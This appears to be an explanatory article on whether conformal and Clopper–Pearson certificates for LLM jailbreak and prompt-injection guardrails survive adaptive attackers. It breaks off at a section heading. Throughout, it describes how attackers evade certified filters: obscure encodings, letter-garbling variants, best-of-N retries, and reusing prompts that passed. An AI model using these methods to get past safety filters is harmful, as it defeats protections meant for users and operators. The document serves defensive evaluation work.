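# Do distribution-free coverage guarantees hold when the attacker adapts to the model?

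## What a conformal guarantee promises and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an error bound on a predictive model's output. For each new input, it returns a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The method requires a sample of labelled cases that the model did not train on, but no knowledge of how the model works and no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. The bound holds whether the sample has fifty cases or fifty thousand. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates recount in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2026). Split conformal prediction, the variant most widely used in practice, appeared in 2002.

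Developers have begun to apply such bounds to guardrails, the filters that block malicious-looking inputs to and outputs from a language model. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) build a guardrail by instructing a general-purpose language model to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. They choose the instructions so that the missed-attack rate, the share of malicious inputs the guardrail lets through, stays below a level α with high probability. The certified guardrails met their targets in held-out tests on four datasets of attacks, which include hidden instructions and attempts to extract confidential data.

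Suppose a company certifies a guardrail of this kind at α = 0.10 and publishes the result. Attackers read about it, open accounts and start probing. They then tailor their inputs to the guardrail, which nobody did for the attacks in the test set. Whether the 10% bound still applies depends on the assumptions behind the certificate (the stated bound and the conditions under which it holds), and the proof is short enough to find the exact step that relies on them.

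### The procedure

Split conformal prediction takes four steps.

1. Train a model on one part of the data and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the candidate answer y fits the input x. Higher is worse.
2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in the training, the calibration set, and compute the score of each one with its true answer.
3. Choose a target miss rate α, sort the n scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
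4. For a new input x, keep every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. The result is the prediction set, C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

A classifier that sorts email into legitimate, spam and phishing can score each possible answer as one minus the probability it gives that answer. If calibration yields a threshold of q = 0.80, the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. An email with probabilities of 0.70 for phishing, 0.25 for spam and 0.05 for legitimate gets the set {phishing, spam}. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer, and a miss is a case where it does not.

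The same scheme applies to a guardrail. Suppose the calibration set is 99 known attacks and the guardrail rates how suspicious each input is from 0 to 1. The score of the answer "attack" is one minus that rating. The guardrail blocks an input whenever "attack" is in the prediction set, so a miss is an attack that gets through. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, (n+1)(1−α) is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and nine calibration attacks score above it.

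The calibration cases have to be new to the model because a model fits its training data better than other data. Scores from training cases would be too low, and so would the threshold. The n+1 corrects for the finite sample. With 100 calibration cases, the 90th smallest score would cover a new case with probability 90/101, about 89.1%, so the formula selects the 91st. If the sample is too small for the target, the required rank exceeds the number of cases. For example, with eight cases and α = 0.10, the required rank is nine. By convention the threshold is then infinite and the method returns a vacuous set, one that contains every possible answer, so a guardrail with too few calibration cases blocks everything.

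Coverage holds even when the model is poor, but the sets get larger. In the guardrail's case this hurts ordinary users, because a filter that is bad at telling attacks from harmless traffic has to block a lot of harmless traffic to catch 90% of attacks.

### The proof, and the line that needs exchangeability

Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and for now we assume that no two scores are equal. We sort the n calibration scores and the new case's score, computed with its true answer, from smallest to largest.

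- The prediction set covers the new case exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of the n+1 scores in the line.
- The new score is equally likely to stand at any of the n+1 places. This line uses exchangeability, and no other line does.
- The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α.

In the worked example this comes to 90/100, the target exactly. In general, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1).

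Exchangeability means that reordering the n+1 cases would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. So do draws without replacement from a finite pool, where each draw affects the next, so exchangeability is a little weaker than independence. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, compare it to putting all n+1 cases in a bag and forgetting their order, after which the new case is equally likely to be any one of them. For the guardrail, someone who saw the 99 calibration attacks and the first real one, without dates, could not pick out the real one better than chance, which is a strong assumption when the attackers have read the certificate.

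Ties between scores can only raise coverage, since a score equal to the threshold stays in the set, but they can also make a filter miss more attacks. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated email filters on 2,000 legitimate messages so that at most 1% of legitimate mail would raise an alarm. When they asked the language model GPT-4o for a phishing probability, it returned only ten distinct values across the whole corpus, and the threshold had to fall on one of them. The filter flagged 0.1% of legitimate mail and caught only 56.4% of the phishing and spam. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way caught 88.7% but flagged 1.5% of legitimate mail. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, the ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate mail, four times the limit, while the conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, so the correction is useful on data that resemble the calibration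 set.

### Three statements about coverage

The proof averages over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Statisticians call the result marginal coverage. This guarantee is easy to overstate. *CORA* (2026), a safety layer for software agents that operate mobile apps, applies a conformal bound to harmful actions. It presents α as a user setting, with α = 0.01 meaning that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions do harm. But its formula bounds the share of all proposed actions that the agent executes and that do harm. An agent that executes a tenth of its proposals and refers the rest could satisfy that bound even if one in ten of the actions it executes did harm.

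A developer also has only one calibration set. That set fixes the threshold, and the true coverage is the share of future cases that score at or below it. A different sample would have given a different threshold. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n independent calibration scores without ties, the true coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, whatever the distribution of the data. This is because the share of the population scoring below each calibration score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n independent uniform draws has that beta distribution.

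For 99 calibration attacks and α = 0.10, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give true coverage below 90%, though often only slightly. About 6% give coverage below 85%, which for the guardrail means a missed-attack rate above 15%. Large shortfalls are more likely with smaller samples. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that with 30 calibration points, coverage drops below 85% with probability about 15% and below 80% with probability about 4%. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.01 takes roughly 900 calibration attacks.

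*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) reports the same variation in a security setting. Its experiment used language models to attribute network attacks automatically, with 200 calibration cases and five random data splits per configuration. In 65 of 72 configurations, the rate of false automatic attributions stayed at or below α on all five splits. In the other seven, at least one split exceeded α, often while the average over the splits stayed below it, which an average guarantee permits. A threshold with no slack would exceed α on nearly half of all splits, so the high pass rate probably means that most of these configurations had rates well below α.

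A stronger statement covers the calibration set that the developer actually drew. With probability at least 1−δ over that draw, the true coverage is at least 1−α. The procedure is the same, but the threshold is stricter. For n = 99, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the beta distribution puts it at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Jawad and colleagues give their certificate in this form. Their guardrail outputs only BLOCK or ALLOW, so it has no threshold to move, and they count misses on the test attacks instead (the same sort of count gives bounds on attack success rates). By the same arithmetic, a single set of instructions fixed in advance would qualify for a certificate at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 with at most four misses in 99 attacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the stronger statement also needs a stronger assumption, independent draws, because under exchangeability alone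 the sample's distribution need not converge to the true one.

Neither statement guarantees coverage for any particular kind of input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% marginal coverage. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. Patients would rather have input-conditional coverage, which is a 95% chance of a correct statement for someone with their own age, history and symptoms.

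The guardrail has the same weakness, and it is worse here because an attacker can choose the kind of attack the guardrail misses, while a patient can't choose to be under 25. Suppose 5% of the attacks in the population the calibration set was drawn from hide their text in an obscure encoding, and the guardrail misses all of them. If it also misses about one in nineteen of the rest, the overall missed-attack rate is 10% and the certificate is still correct.

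When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage for every single input without assumptions about the distribution and still give useful sets. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method did have this guarantee for every distribution. For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, we can alter the true distribution slightly so that the pair (x, y) occurs with probability ε, say one in a million. Under the altered distribution, y is the right answer at x, so the method must include y in its set at x with probability at least 1−α. But with 99 calibration cases, the chance that the added pair appears among them is below one in ten thousand. The calibration data therefore have almost the same distribution either way, so the method must include y almost as often under the original distribution, and letting ε shrink to zero removes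 the "almost". Since y was arbitrary, every answer must appear in the set with probability at least 1−α, which is no better than ignoring the data and returning the set of all answers with probability 1−α.

Weaker versions are partly achievable. One could ask for coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups. Barber and colleagues prove that this requires prediction sets essentially as large as those the ordinary method gives at a tenth of the miss rate, so 99.5% sets where 95% would have done. Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups that the developer names beforehand, by computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. At α = 0.10, each group needs at least nine such cases before its sets exclude anything. A guardrail can therefore have a separate certificate for each known family of attacks with enough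 calibration cases, but not for a family that nobody has thought of.

### "Distribution-free" and the three kinds of change

"Distribution-free" means that the data may follow any distribution, provided the new cases follow the same one as the calibration cases. The standard guarantee does not cover a change of distribution, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) warns against reading the phrase as if it did. The company's guardrail faces three changes of distribution, and each one invalidates the second line of the proof.

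In the simplest case, the attacker picks inputs after calibration. In the example above, attackers who send only the obscure encoding raise the missed-attack rate from 10% to 100%, even though the model, the threshold and the definition of an attack stay the same. This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The attackers don't need access to the model's internals. They can also learn which attacks the calibration set lacked from a published certificate that lists its test datasets. Attackers can lower coverage by manipulating the inputs directly as well. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports coverage 42.6 percentage points below a 90% target in the band of questions the manipulation was aimed at.

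An adaptive attacker can also learn across attempts, choosing each attack after seeing the defence or the results of earlier tries. Even if the first attempt were drawn from the calibration distribution, the twentieth, shaped by nineteen refusals, would not be. Prinster and colleagues study this pattern without an attacker, in learning systems that select their own next experiment, for instance in protein design, so that the distribution of each new input depends on all the data before it. They prove that a valid conformal set exists in theory for practically any joint distribution of the data. Computing it in general requires knowing that distribution and summing over every ordering of the cases, which is infeasible for all but tiny samples. Their practical algorithms avoid this problem by using the system's selection rule, which is known because it is the experimenter's own software, whereas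 a defender doesn't know the attacker's rule. Online methods don't need the rule, but they guarantee only long-run coverage, not coverage on any single attempt.

The third change, a patch, needs no attacker. A patch is any change to the model, its instructions or its filters after a test, and it replaces the score function. The calibration scores then come from the old system and the new case's score from the new one, so there is no reason to expect the new score to be equally likely to fall at any rank among them. Bista and colleagues prescribe freezing the updated scorer, collecting and scoring a fresh calibration set, and recomputing the threshold before deploying. The set must be fresh because a developer who writes the patch after studying the misses in the old set has in effect trained on those cases, and their scores under the patched system will be too low. One of Jawad and colleagues'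 two methods has this problem because it repeatedly rewrites the guardrail's instructions in response to certification results. To keep the certificate valid, they give the search access to the held-out attacks only through an interface that returns coarse answers and shuts down once its budget runs out. Without such a safeguard, a team that patches every week needs a new batch of labelled attacks every week, and the batch has to resemble what attackers will send next.

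## Bounding attack success, and what repeated attempts do to the bound

The certificate for a BLOCK-or-ALLOW guardrail is computed from the number of attacks it misses in a test. If k out of m attacks not used to build the guardrail get past it, the missed-attack rate in this sample is k/m. The true rate may well be higher, since a lucky draw of test attacks can make a poor guardrail look good. The developer needs to know how much higher it could be.

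### From a count of misses to a bound

The usual tool is a confidence bound that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. If the m attacks are independent draws from one source, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution that depends only on m and the true missed-attack rate R. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest value of R at which the probability of k or fewer misses is at least δ. The true rate exceeds this bound only when the test set happens to contain unusually few misses, which occurs with probability at most δ, whatever kinds of attack the source produces.

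Suppose a guardrail stops all 300 attacks in a test, and take δ = 0.05. If its true missed-attack rate is R, it stops all 300 with probability (1−R)^300, which falls to 0.05 at R = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.0099. The developer can state with 95% confidence that the missed-attack rate is at most about 1.0%. Three misses would raise the bound to about 2.6%, although the observed rate would be only 1%. For k misses in m attacks, the bound is the 1−δ quantile of a Beta(k+1, m−k) distribution. With no misses, the bound is close to 3/m, so certifying a rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

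Developers usually test several candidates, and picking the best after seeing the results weakens the bound, because the winner may have done well by luck. CPS (certified prompt search), the simpler of the two procedures that Jawad and colleagues propose, corrects for this. It first generates a fixed pool of twenty candidate sets of instructions for the guardrail, using only training data. It then runs every candidate on the held-out attacks and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each at δ/20 instead of δ, which keeps the chance that any of the twenty bounds is wrong at or below δ. Among the candidates whose bound is no higher than α, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless traffic. If no candidate qualifies, it returns nothing. The correction increases the bound by a fairly small amount. In the example of 300 attacks without a miss, choosing among twenty candidates raises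 it from 1.0% to 2.0%.

Jawad and colleagues ran CPS with δ = 0.10 in twelve settings that involved prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. The settings combined two language models as the guardrail, two datasets, and target rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS certified a candidate in eight settings, and each one stayed within its target on the test data. It certified nothing in the other four, three of which had the 10% target. At that target, CPS certified a candidate only with GPT-4o mini on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in otherwise harmless text. The chosen candidate missed 6% of test attacks and passed 84% of harmless inputs, while the instructions the search started from missed 60% of attacks.

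Sample size explains some of the failures. The smaller dataset, Deepset, had only 149 attacks for certification, so under the formula a candidate qualifies for the 10% target only if it misses at most five (3.4%). On BIPIA, which had 903 attacks, a candidate can miss up to 67 (7.4%). But CPS also found no qualifying candidate on BIPIA at the 20% target with GPT-5.4 mini, and a shortage of data does not explain this failure well. The software that generated the candidates is designed for good average accuracy, and none of its candidates missed few enough attacks.

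CRISP keeps rewriting the instructions as it searches, so it can approach a target that a fixed pool misses. It certified a candidate in all twelve settings, but the certified guardrail sometimes blocked many harmless inputs. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA at the 10% target, it missed only 2% of test attacks but blocked 42% of harmless inputs. When Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA data fifty times, every certified guardrail met its target. CRISP's guardrails tended to miss fewer attacks than allowed, averaging 9% where the limit was 20% and 15% where it was 30%.

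### What retrying does to an average

All these rates are for a single attempt, but an attacker who gets a BLOCK can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1−p)^N. At p = 0.01, that is 63% after 100 attempts. At p = 0.10, the level the company in the running example certified, the attacker has a 52% chance after seven attempts and a 90% chance after 22.

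Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, make the same calculation and caution that it need not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. Unequal difficulty can greatly change how often an attacker succeeds. If one attack prompt in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%. Repeating a failed prompt is then pointless, but an attacker who tries different prompts at random finds one that works after about a hundred tries and can then reuse it. In 1,000 attempts, this attacker succeeds about 900 times, compared with about ten times if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The attacker can also publish the prompt so that others can use it without searching.

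Real systems probably fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table shows the case where success rates across prompts follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. The average is also 1%, but most prompts have rates close to zero and a few have rates above 10%.

| How success rates vary between prompts | Prompts that have worked after 1 try | After 100 tries each | After 1,000 tries each | Chance that a prompt that worked once works again |
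|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| Rates vary, most of them near zero | 1% | 22% | 37% | 10% |
| One prompt in a hundred always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

When success rates vary more across prompts, an attacker gains less from retrying a failed prompt and more from reusing one that worked. A test that tries each prompt once measures only the first column of figures, which is the same in all three cases, so a Clopper–Pearson bound computed from it is equally correct for all three. The developer has to try each prompt several times to tell the cases apart. With 300 prompts and ten tries each, the first and last cases would both produce about 30 successes, but these would come from about 29 prompts in the first case and about three in the last.

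The guardrails of Jawad and colleagues belong in the bottom row, at least in principle. They run the language model at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words, so the same input gets the same verdict every time. An attacker therefore gains nothing by resending a blocked input, but can reuse one that passed until someone patches the guardrail.

Chat models usually run with some randomness, so an attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model from Meta. None succeeded in the main benchmark, where the model answered each request once. In a separate experiment, the model answered each request 100 times at a common default temperature, and 25 of the 50 requests succeeded according to a judge model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were.

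A cruder judge, which only checked for stock refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes, even though the answers included incoherent and unrelated text. Repeated attempts give the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of answers, independently each time, then after 100 attempts per request it will report success on about 63% of requests, even for a model that never complied with any.

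### How success grows when requests differ in difficulty

Making 1,000 attempts on every request in a benchmark takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes N attempts on a request and needs only one to succeed. SABER uses the model behind the middle row of the table: each request has its own success rate, the rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, and attempts on one request are independent. When N is large, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail then shrinks in proportion to N^(−a).

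To use this, the developer makes n attempts on every request, estimates a from the success counts, and extrapolates:

share holding out after N ≈ (share holding out after n) × (n/N)^a

If 20% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, about 10% will still not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts, and about 5% after 10,000. A small a means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so the unsuccessful share falls slowly.

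The obvious alternative to SABER is to put each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1−p)^N. This goes wrong for requests with no success in the first 100 attempts, because it treats them as unbreakable. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. They used the first 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000. SABER was off by 1.7 percentage points on average and the alternative by 12.0. One of the attacks randomly garbles and recapitalizes letters. Its actual success rate against GPT-4.1 mini was 92.6% under one of the judges, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the alternative 77.2%.

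The garbling attack also shows why testing each attack only once can mislead a developer about which one to defend against. Against GPT-4.1 mini, it succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text that the attacker appends to a request. By the fifteenth attempt it had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 attempts its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

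Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. Biroli's model borrows from the physics of glasses and treats each attempt as a jump over a barrier. Part of the barrier is fixed by the request, and the rest varies randomly with each rewording. Under this model, success rates across requests follow a roughly log-normal distribution, in which extremely resistant requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution. The exponent therefore gradually rises with more attempts. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 by somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

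The difference matters for long extrapolations. Biroli fitted both statistical models to at most 100 variants per request, then predicted the share of requests for which every variant would fail in up to 10,000 attempts, for two open language models from the Qwen family. The barrier model was off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model by factors of about 1.7 and 2. If the exponent does rise, a curve with a fixed exponent fitted to the early attempts will tend to overstate the share of requests for which every variant fails, so a defender relying on it would underestimate the risk.

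Biroli also distinguishes rewording the request from sampling another answer to the same wording. At first, both help the attacker about equally. Based on the fitted barriers, further answers to the same wording help less and less from around the second answer for Llama-3.1-8B and around the fifteenth for Gemma-2-9B. An evaluation that only resamples or only rewords can therefore miss the more efficient attack.

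Both approaches have limits as evidence of safety. Biroli's data come from open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with random noise added to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do. In a blind check of completions from one model, people agreed with only 14% of the successes flagged by the main automated judge and 79% of those flagged by a stricter one, though the curve had a similar shape under both. Once only the hardest request in a 400-request benchmark is left, the curve reflects that request alone. More fundamentally, both approaches rely on fitted curves. SABER's confidence intervals depend on assuming a Beta distribution and independent attempts, so they are not distribution-free.

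### A guarantee on the number of attempts

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of attempts without either assumption. It defines the time to unsafe sampling, T, as the number of responses a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For each new prompt x, the method returns a number L(x) such that T is at least L(x) with a chosen probability, say 90%. If L(x) is 40, the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the fortieth. Here a miss is a prompt that produces an unsafe response sooner than its bound.

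The method starts with an ordinary model that predicts the quantiles of T for each prompt. If the predictions were exact, the 10% quantile would be the right bound. Since they aren't, the method uses a calibration set to find which predicted quantile actually fails 10% of the time.

A well-behaved model may produce an unsafe response once in a million tries, which is too rare for a developer to keep sampling until one appears. The developer therefore caps the number of responses for each prompt. If none of them is unsafe, the developer knows only that T, the number of responses until the first unsafe one, exceeds the cap. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The same thing happens when a clinical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Discarding the censored prompts would leave mainly those that failed early and make the model look less safe than it is, while treating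 them as permanently safe would make it look safer than it is.

Davidov and colleagues correct for this with inverse-censoring weights. To check a candidate bound of 200 for a prompt, the developer needs a cap of at least 200, and only some prompts will have one. The method weights each of these prompts by one over its probability of getting a sufficient cap. If that probability was one in four, the prompt counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar prompts that the developer didn't test far enough. The weighted share of failures is then an unbiased estimate of the true miss rate. The method computes this estimate for successively higher predicted quantiles, starting with the most cautious, and keeps the last one before the estimate exceeds α.

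The developer sets the caps and so knows these probabilities exactly, provided the caps are fixed before sampling starts. In a clinical trial they are usually unknown. Raising the cap on a prompt because its first answers looked suspicious would invalidate the correction. The developer can also choose the caps to use a limited sampling budget efficiently. In the version that worked best, each prompt gets either enough responses to check the relevant bounds or none at all, and prompts that need more responses to check are less likely to be picked. An upper limit on the bound keeps the weights from growing too large.

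The theorem holds for any model and any distribution of prompts, however bad the initial predictions are. With n calibration prompts and no weight above γ, the following is true with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n)

The last term accounts for the finite sample and the weights, and it can be large. With γ = 2, δ = 0.05 and a calibration set of 20,000 prompts, it lowers a 90% target to a guarantee of about 86%. With 300 prompts, the guarantee falls to 54%.

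Measured coverage was much closer to the target. Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, complete 99,442 sentence openings from a dataset built to provoke toxic language. An automated classifier labeled the roughly 30 million completions as toxic or not. The optimized method stayed close to 90% coverage at every budget tested, and its bounds became longer, and so more useful, as the budget grew. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. A simpler scheme that set the caps at random, without regard to the prompt, fell short of the target at small budgets. On synthetic data, however, the uncalibrated bounds failed to meet the target, while the optimized ones again stayed near 90%.

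The guarantee allows any dependence between attempts on the same prompt, so the attempts may even come from a jailbreaking program that rewrites its text after every refusal. This improves on 1 − (1−p)^N, which assumes that attempts are independent. But the prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and the attempts must be generated by the same process as in calibration. If the developer calibrates by asking for fresh answers to a fixed prompt, as in these experiments, and the attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal, T has a different distribution and the bound may fail. To cover a jailbreaking program, the developer would have to calibrate with that program.

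The guarantee is also an average over prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn against expecting 90% coverage among only the prompts with the highest bounds. If a service cut off each prompt just before its L(x)-th answer, at most about 10% of prompts drawn from the calibration distribution would yield anything unsafe, ignoring the finite-sample term. This limit stops an attacker from retrying one prompt indefinitely, but the chance of at least one success still grows with the number of prompts, and with 22 such prompts it could reach 90%.

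### A hundred tries against a certified guardrail

Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrails against repeated attempts, which the certificate does not cover. They took 30 attacks from the BIPIA test data and made variants of each by scrambling letters, altering capitalization, substituting look-alike characters or adding harmless text around the malicious instruction. They tested every guardrail on the same variants and counted an attack as missed if any of its first N variants got through.

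The guardrail built with MIPROv2 reached a missed-attack rate of 0.8 by N = 40, and the one built with GEPA reached 0.8 by N = 100. Neither prompt optimizer had a constraint on missed attacks. The guardrail that CRISP had certified at α = 0.10 stayed at or below 0.07 through N = 100.

The CRISP guardrail missed 2% of BIPIA attacks in the single-attempt test. If attempts were independent, a 2% chance per attempt would give an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The observed rate after 100 variants was only 0.07, so variants of one attack evidently tend to fail together, as one would expect when prompts differ a lot in difficulty. Some of the resistance probably also comes from overblocking, since the guardrail blocked 42% of harmless inputs. The 0.07 rate represents only two misses in 30 attacks, for which the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 20% at 95% confidence. The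 result is encouraging but does not establish that the rate after 100 variants is below 10%.

A developer can also certify against repeated attempts by treating a whole campaign of 100 variants as one case and counting a miss whenever any of them gets through. The Clopper–Pearson bound still applies, because it doesn't require a case to be a single input. Three hundred campaigns without a miss would bound the campaign success rate at 1.0%, and would require 30,000 queries to the guardrail. The bound would hold for attackers who generate their variants in the same way and stop at 100, but would cover someone who studies each refusal before writing the next variant only if the test variants had been written that way too.

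Kaneko and Baldwin's *Bits Leaked per Query* tested seven models and three kinds of attack, and found that attackers who used the model's output to choose their next query needed far fewer queries than those who paraphrased blindly. Success took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities behind each word, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full reasoning. A limit of 100 attempts may therefore be strict or generous, depending on what the service reveals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

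An upper bound on attack success can thus fail as soon as someone invents a better attack. A lower bound is more robust, because an attacker can always use the attack that the developer tested. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the probability that a conversation leads a model to a catastrophic response. They generate the conversations by random walks over a network of related questions, and one version adapts when the model refuses. For the worst model they tested, the lower end of the interval was as high as 70%. Unless that model is changed, the best available attack on it succeeds at least that often, up to the confidence level of the interval.

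## When the attack comes after calibration

How far a better attack can push misses above their upper bound depends on how much it changes the data. The excess is provably limited, even when the attacker chooses the attack after learning the developer's fixed threshold.

### How much coverage an attack can remove

Coverage is the probability of a single event, that the true answer's score s is at most the threshold q. Call the distribution of the calibration cases P and the distribution of the attacker's cases Q. The attack changes the probability of that event from P(s ≤ q) to Q(s ≤ q). The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is therefore at least as large as the difference for s ≤ q:

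coverage under attack ≥ coverage before the attack − TV(P, Q)

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) proves this bound for coverage averaged over calibration sets. The argument also works for each calibration set separately, so the bound holds even if the attacker has seen the threshold and chosen Q to exploit it.

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. When attackers switch entirely to the obscure encoding, which made up 5% of the calibration attacks, the distance is 0.95, so the bound does not rule out the fall in coverage from 90% to zero. The bound is more useful when the attacker controls only part of the traffic. If 10% of cases come from the attacker and the rest are unchanged, the distance is at most 0.10, so overall coverage can't fall by more than 10 percentage points.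 Coverage on the attacker's cases can fall to zero, however.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that requires neither independent cases nor a single calibration distribution. For each of the n calibration cases, they swap it with the new case and measure the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and swapped sequences. The coverage loss is at most the sum of these n distances divided by n+1. This bound can be looser than the one from the direct argument. If all cases are independent and each calibration case's distribution is at distance 0.2 from the new case's, it allows a loss of almost 36 points, compared with 20 for the direct argument.

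Both bounds also hold if we replace the distance between the cases with the distance between their scores, which is often much smaller. If attackers translate their messages into French and the guardrail scores them exactly as before, the distance between the messages is close to 1 but the distance between the scores is 0. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) narrows the comparison further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is based only on events of the form "the score is at most t". In one of its examples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound can guarantee 90% coverage, which the total variation bound can't do at any setting of α.

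The developer can't compute any of these distances when publishing the certificate, because the attacker hasn't produced Q yet. Correia and Louizos consider total variation impractical to estimate even afterwards without knowing the two densities. They propose bounds that a developer can compute from samples of scores, but these limit only the average loss over all values of α and still require examples from the new distribution.

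An evaluator who can score the same cases with and without the attack can calculate the loss exactly. Some cases start at or below the threshold and end above it, so their sets lose the true answer. Others cross in the opposite direction. Cases that stay on one side cancel out, which leaves

coverage lost = share of cases pushed out − share of cases pulled in

Whichever way an attack moves the scores, coverage changes only when true answers cross the threshold. A modest change in scores can therefore remove all coverage if the true answers were close to the threshold. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows such a collapse without an attacker. Li calibrated network-traffic classifiers on one dataset at α = 0.10 and ran them on another. The miss rate was 100% in all 12 combinations, including one in which the model's top guess was right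 78% of the time. That model had been so confident on its original data that the threshold admitted only answers with a probability of practically 1. The failure was easy to see because nearly all the prediction sets were empty.

### Peers who agree on a wrong answer

Systems that combine several language models often let each model read the others' answers before giving its own. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Yibo Hu and Hanyu Su tested what happens to a conformal guarantee when an attacker writes the other models' answers.

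The main experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model first answered alone. Hu and Su scored each answer as one minus the probability the model gave it, and used half of the solo answers to set the threshold for α = 0.10. Each model then answered the same questions again, this time with each question followed by six one-line messages from invented peers who all named the same wrong option. Hu and Su averaged the results over 2,000 random splits of the data and repeated the experiment with three sets of messages.

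With one threshold for all four models, coverage was 90.0% when they answered alone and 73.9% with the unanimous peers present. The threshold was already very loose, keeping any option with a probability of at least 0.04%, because three of the models sometimes gave the correct answer almost no probability even when alone. The peers pushed the probability of many correct answers below even that level. Giving one of the peers a title such as "committee chair" barely changed the average. In a broader test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8%.

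The crossing identity holds on the first set of messages. The peers pushed 19.8% of all question–model pairs out of coverage and pulled 3.2% in. The difference of 16.6 points matches the measured fall from 90.1% to 73.5%. About 22% of the sets that had contained the correct answer lost it, and about a third of those that had lacked it gained it. Where a set gained the correct answer, the model had usually been confident in a wrong answer of its own, and when the peers drew probability away from that answer, some of it went to the correct one. When the peers gave mixed answers, more pairs moved in (6.1%) than out (2.0%), so coverage rose.

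### A large failure behind a small change in the average

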